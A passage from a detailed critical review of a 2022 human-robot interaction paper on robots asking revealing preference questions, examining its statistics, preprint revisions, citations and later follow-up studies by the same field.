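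The stacking task also doesn't show that people can recognise a robot that isn't ready. In every case described, the robot soon learned what the person wanted, so anything that made it look more confident would have led people to stop sooner and appear to judge well. Separating good judgement from general trust would require some robots that had learned the wrong thing. The sorting task comes closer to this, but participants there only gave ratings and didn't decide whether to deploy the robot.

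### Ten people counted as many more

The analyses of both in-person studies count repeated ratings from the same person as if they came from different people. Lazic (2010) illustrates this error in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* with an invented experiment in which researchers split ten rats into two groups, test each rat on three days and analyse the 30 results as if they came from 30 rats. They report 28 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating how much results vary. The correct number for ten rats is 8, which changes the p-value for the same test statistic from .045 to .069.

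The robot studies show the same sign. When ten people each rate two methods, the comparison should have 9 degrees of freedom. The first in-person study reports F(1, 78), which implies 80 separate ratings, or 40 for each method. The source of the 40 is unclear, since ten people doing three tasks would give 30 for each method. The later study reports t(38), which implies 20 ratings for each method and would fit counting each of the ten people twice. The tests in the online surveys do have the degrees of freedom expected from 50 participants.

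How much this matters depends on how similar each person's ratings were. In the worst case, if each participant in the first in-person study gave a method the same rating every time, the 40 ratings of that method would carry only as much information as ten, and the standard errors would double. If people's ratings of the two methods were also unrelated, the difference in how revealing the questions seemed would still be significant (p of about .03), but the differences in ease and focus would not be (p of about .13 and .14). The confidence interval for the learned behaviour would run from 0.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, which is too wide to show that the two methods learned equally well.

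After the same correction, the sorting task's results would still be significant, with p about .04 for the shelf and below .01 for both the position and how interpretable the robot seemed. So the main finding, that people understand the robot better with the combined method, probably holds despite the error, but the size of the effect is less certain. In *Crisis Ahead?*, Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022) found that user studies of robots often have small samples, and explained that when such studies detect an effect, they tend to overestimate it.

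### Comparisons the studies left out

Neither in-person study included a robot that asked random or purely revealing questions. The comparison with informative questions shows that taking the viewer into account helps, but not that the robot needs to balance two aims. A purely revealing robot might have been just as clear and learned well enough for these tasks. Only the simulations suggest otherwise, and the difference in regret after 20 questions was small in them.

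The studies also leave out a simpler alternative, in which the robot asks informative questions and occasionally plays back the motion it would currently choose. The researchers had already programmed such a playback for the end of each task. The playback wouldn't show directly which features the robot was unsure about, but it might have been enough to help people decide when to stop.

### Confusion about what to answer

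Habibian and colleagues report that some participants didn't know which part of a question to focus on, a problem their ratings didn't capture. For example, one motion might carry the dishes at the right height but fail to stack them, while the other stacks them but carries them at the wrong height. The researchers expected people to choose the motion that met the preference they cared about more, but some found this confusing.

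As a remedy, they propose that the robot vary several features in questions meant to reveal what it has learned, but only one in questions meant to gather information. They present this as a working hypothesis for future research. It is hard to apply to the combined method, which tries to do both with the same question, so the robot might have to alternate between the two kinds. Varying only one feature also resembles the penalty on multi-feature questions that Bıyık and colleagues had tried in 2019.

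The confusing questions are also hard to replace with simpler ones. When a person chooses between a low motion and a high one, with everything else equal, the robot learns which height they prefer but little about how much height matters compared with stacking. To learn that, it has to ask a question that sets height against stacking, or infer the answer from how often the person hesitates or makes mistakes. When the robot can't satisfy both preferences, the confusing question is the one it most needs to ask. If the arm can carry the dishes low and stack them, the relative importance of the two hardly matters.

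The authors also acknowledge that motion is only one way for a robot to communicate, and suggest combining it with language, touch or augmented reality. The robot could tell the person aloud which difference between two motions to look at, but none of the four studies tried this.

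## How the paper was revised, cited and built on

Habibian and colleagues posted a first version of their paper in July 2021, 14 months before the journal published it. Both versions contain the same formulas, simulations and studies with people. The revision changed the description of the results and the amount of evidence a reader could check.

### From preprint to journal

In the preprint's abstract, Habibian and colleagues wrote that onlookers "often" find informative questions arbitrary and misleading, but they changed "often" to "may" in the journal version. The weaker word better fits the middling ratings in the sorting task. But in the revised introduction, the researchers promise to "experimentally demonstrate" that people find these questions misleading, and in both versions they conclude that people see the questions as "random and misleading".

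The largest addition is a statistical appendix with averages and test results for the simulations and all four studies. The preprint showed most of these results only as graphs. The appendix made the analysis much easier to check but introduced new mistakes, such as the duplicated row of ratings for the cup in the sorting task.

Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey also corrected a table from the first in-person study. In the preprint, the table gave an F of 10.55 for how much the questions revealed and 27.81 for how focused the robot seemed, while the text had these the other way round. The appendix confirms that the text was right. Ratings of how much the questions revealed differed by 2.10 points between the two methods, and the appendix lists a spread of 0.28. For two groups of equal size and spread, this gives an F of 2.10² / (2 × 0.28²), or about 28. The calculation assumes that 0.28 is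 a standard error, although the appendix labels it a standard deviation. With 40 ratings per method, a standard deviation that small would give an F above 1,000.

Other additions make the method clearer. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey explained how the robot generates its list of questions, acknowledged that a confident robot may still be wrong, and stressed that the simulation results came from simulated people. They probably made some of these changes in response to reviewers.

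In one addition, the authors explain that they didn't know participants' true preferences in the first in-person study. This raises the question of how they calculated regret in the later stacking task, which they still don't explain.

A few errors remained in the revised paper. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey still describe the combined method's questions as easier for simulated people to answer than informative questions, although the figures in their new appendix don't support this. They also still write that human error approaches the best performance of an informative robot when people remember at least three questions. They must mean a revealing robot, because the informative one left people with the largest error.

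### Who has cited it

By March 2026, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, had counted 13 citations of the paper. *Asking Smarter Questions*, by Merker and colleagues from outside the authors' group, cites it only in passing, for the idea of making a robot's learning transparent to its teacher. Merker and colleagues don't use the paper's model of what people infer or compare their method with the paper's. Nobody appears to have published a replication or a detailed criticism.

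### Questions beside other signals

The Virginia Tech group later treated questions as one of many ways for a robot to show what it has learned. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues surveyed these methods in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), which the International Journal of Robotics Research published in 2025. They distinguish implicit communication, in which people draw conclusions from the robot's behaviour while teaching it, from explicit communication, in which the robot turns its learning into a separate signal, such as a sentence, image or vibration. Questions are implicit, as are the forces a person feels when pushing a robot arm to correct its path.

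In one of the survey's examples, augmented reality shows the path the robot has learned, while signals the person can feel mark the parts it is unsure about. This resembles the learning summary in the 2022 paper, with the display showing the averages and touch conveying the spreads.

In the survey, Habibian and colleagues view ordinary active learning more favourably than they did in the 2022 paper. They note that when a robot shows people behaviours it is uncertain about, what it communicates can match its learning more closely. This is close to Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz's view that active learning is already transparent. Habibian and colleagues also point out that people can interpret the same motion differently. Someone who sees an autonomous car merge in front of another might conclude that it has learned to drive aggressively, or only that it has learned to change lanes.

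The group has since adopted a more general measure of good communication, which Losey describes in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, a 2025 summary of five years of its research:

I(u_H; θ | x) = H(u_H | x) − H(u_H | x, θ)

Here u_H is what the person does next, x is the current situation, and θ stands for the parameters the robot has learned, such as the weights of a neural network. The score is high when the person's teaching depends strongly on what the robot has learned. The robot can work out which signals raise the score by watching how a particular person responds, whereas the 2022 method assumes one formula for everyone. But the score could be just as high if the person consistently misread the signals, for example by always taking the signal for "unsure" to mean "sure".

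To give explicit signals, the group wrapped inflatable bags around a robot arm, where people can feel them while guiding it. The robot trains several control policies on the same lessons and compares the actions they produce. The bags inflate when the policies disagree and deflate when they agree, so the robot can show that it is unsure without changing its motions.

Questions don't have this advantage, because the same motions must gather information and reveal what the robot has learned. Losey describes a similar conflict for robots that share control with a person, where the group makes the robot's motion as clear as possible while keeping its performance within set limits. The same approach could work for questions. A designer could have the robot choose the most revealing question that provides at least half the largest available information gain, and would no longer need λ to add bits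 to a probability. In the dish example, the question in which both motions stack the dishes provides 0.026 bits, which is 57% of the 0.046 bits from the question in which only the low motion does, so the robot could ask the clearer question.

Communication takes effort, because designers have to create the signals and users have to interpret them. In a game-theoretic analysis, the group concluded that this effort isn't worthwhile when the possible gain in performance is negligible or when people struggle to understand the signal.

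Both conditions matter for the 2022 method. Some participants didn't know which part of a question to focus on. Because the method keeps λ fixed, it still gives up information for clarity even when the person can't follow. The condition about performance is harder to apply, because in the stacking task clearer questions saved people time even though the robot had already learned what they wanted.

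### Telling the person in words

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, took a more direct approach, in which the robot names the feature it is unsure about. Their robot learns from demonstrations. Suppose someone repeatedly shows it how to carry a coffee cup, always keeping the cup upright but passing a laptop at different distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was concentrating on the cup. The model therefore gives each feature an attention level, β:

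P(demonstration) ∝ exp( β₁θ₁f₁ + β₂θ₂f₂ + … )

If β is zero for the laptop, the demonstrations are equally likely whatever the person's true weight on the laptop, so they contain no information about that weight.

To find neglected features, the robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this with the variation from simulated demonstrators who did or didn't pay attention to the feature, then picks the most probable set of neglected features. A language model removes features that don't matter for the task. The robot then tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. It uses the new demonstrations mainly for the features it named and the old ones for the rest.

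Twelve people tried this with a real Franka arm. Before asking for demonstrations, the robot either gave no hint, played the motion it would currently choose, or named the feature it was unsure about. The 2022 studies did not include the playback, a simple alternative. People who saw it often misread it and emphasised the wrong feature in their demonstrations, while those who heard the robot name the feature overwhelmingly emphasised the right one.

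This is evidence against relying on a single motion, but it doesn't test the 2022 method, which relies on the differences between two.

Merker and colleagues then measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward function, on a scale based on the range of rewards among the test trajectories:

| Before asking for demonstrations | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Robot gave no hint | −0.018 |
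| Robot played its current motion | −0.016 |
| Robot named the feature | +0.021 |

The explanation did significantly better than either alternative (p < .001), but this depended on the extra weight the robot gave the neglected feature when learning from the demonstrations. The robot added this weight only after an explanation, because only then was there good reason to think people were focusing on that feature. Without the extra weight, the result for explanations fell to −0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. So the explanations seem to have helped largely by changing how the robot interpreted the demonstrations that followed.

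The robot's words could also be ambiguous. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people showed it a safe working distance and others kept the arm as far away as possible. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey suggest showing the intended behaviour alongside the feature's name.

### Explaining comparison questions

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, which appeared in October 2026, Merker and colleagues combined this diagnosis with preference questions. The robot first corrects its prior, the belief it holds before asking anything:

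| Type of feature | Robot's starting belief about its weight |
|---|---|
| Well demonstrated | The estimate from the demonstrations |
| Neglected | No preferred value |
| Irrelevant to the task | Close to zero |

The robot then selects questions by information gain. Since most of its uncertainty is about the neglected features, the best questions tend to compare motions that differ in those features. The robot can also name these features and ask the person to focus on them when comparing the motions, in which case it interprets the answer as if the other features had no influence.

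This is another way to solve the problem in the dish example. The robot could show a low motion that stacks the dishes and a high one that doesn't, and tell the person to consider only height. If the person did so, the unstacked dishes wouldn't affect the answer, and the robot would still gain about 0.046 bits under the 2022 answer model. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey change the motions so that people will interpret them correctly, whereas Merker, Walker and Bobu tell people what to look at.

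In simulations of an arm carrying a utensil or a coffee cup, the corrected prior improved reward over standard active learning from the same demonstrations by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement in any of 20 set-ups was 30.8%, after four questions.

Adding explanations improved performance at first, but when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. Answers about the laptop alone can't show how much it matters compared with keeping the cup upright.

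The user study tested the corrected prior and the explanations separately and together. Twelve people each tried all four combinations, answering ten questions for each of two tasks, so each person answered 80 questions. They watched simulated motions of a robot arm carrying a mug. The researchers told them to aim to keep the mug upright and close to the table, and to keep it away from the laptop and the person. Because the researchers had set these goals, they could measure directly how well the robot learned them, which Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey couldn't do in their first in-person study.

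Twelve people each tried all four versions, and both changes significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions. The corrected prior had a larger effect (F(1, 11) = 126.68, p < .001) than the explanations (F(1, 11) = 71.92, p < .001), and each helped more when combined with the other (p = .002). Explanations also made questions easier to answer (p = .002), made their purpose clearer (p = .026) and reduced workload (p = .002). But participants didn't significantly prefer any version, and one liked balancing the features without being told where to look.

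These results show that words can help people give more useful answers. But the robot always named the right feature, so the study doesn't show what happens when it names the wrong one. Merker and colleagues also didn't ask participants what the robot had learned or let them decide when to deploy it, and those answers and decisions were the main outcomes of the 2022 paper's second in-person study.

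Words also leave out things that motions can show. If a robot tells someone it is unsure about height, the person still doesn't know which heights it is considering or whether it has learned to stack the dishes. A revealing question can show both, and a short sentence could point out which difference matters. Neither group has tested combining a revealing question with an explanation, or compared explained questions with revealing ones.
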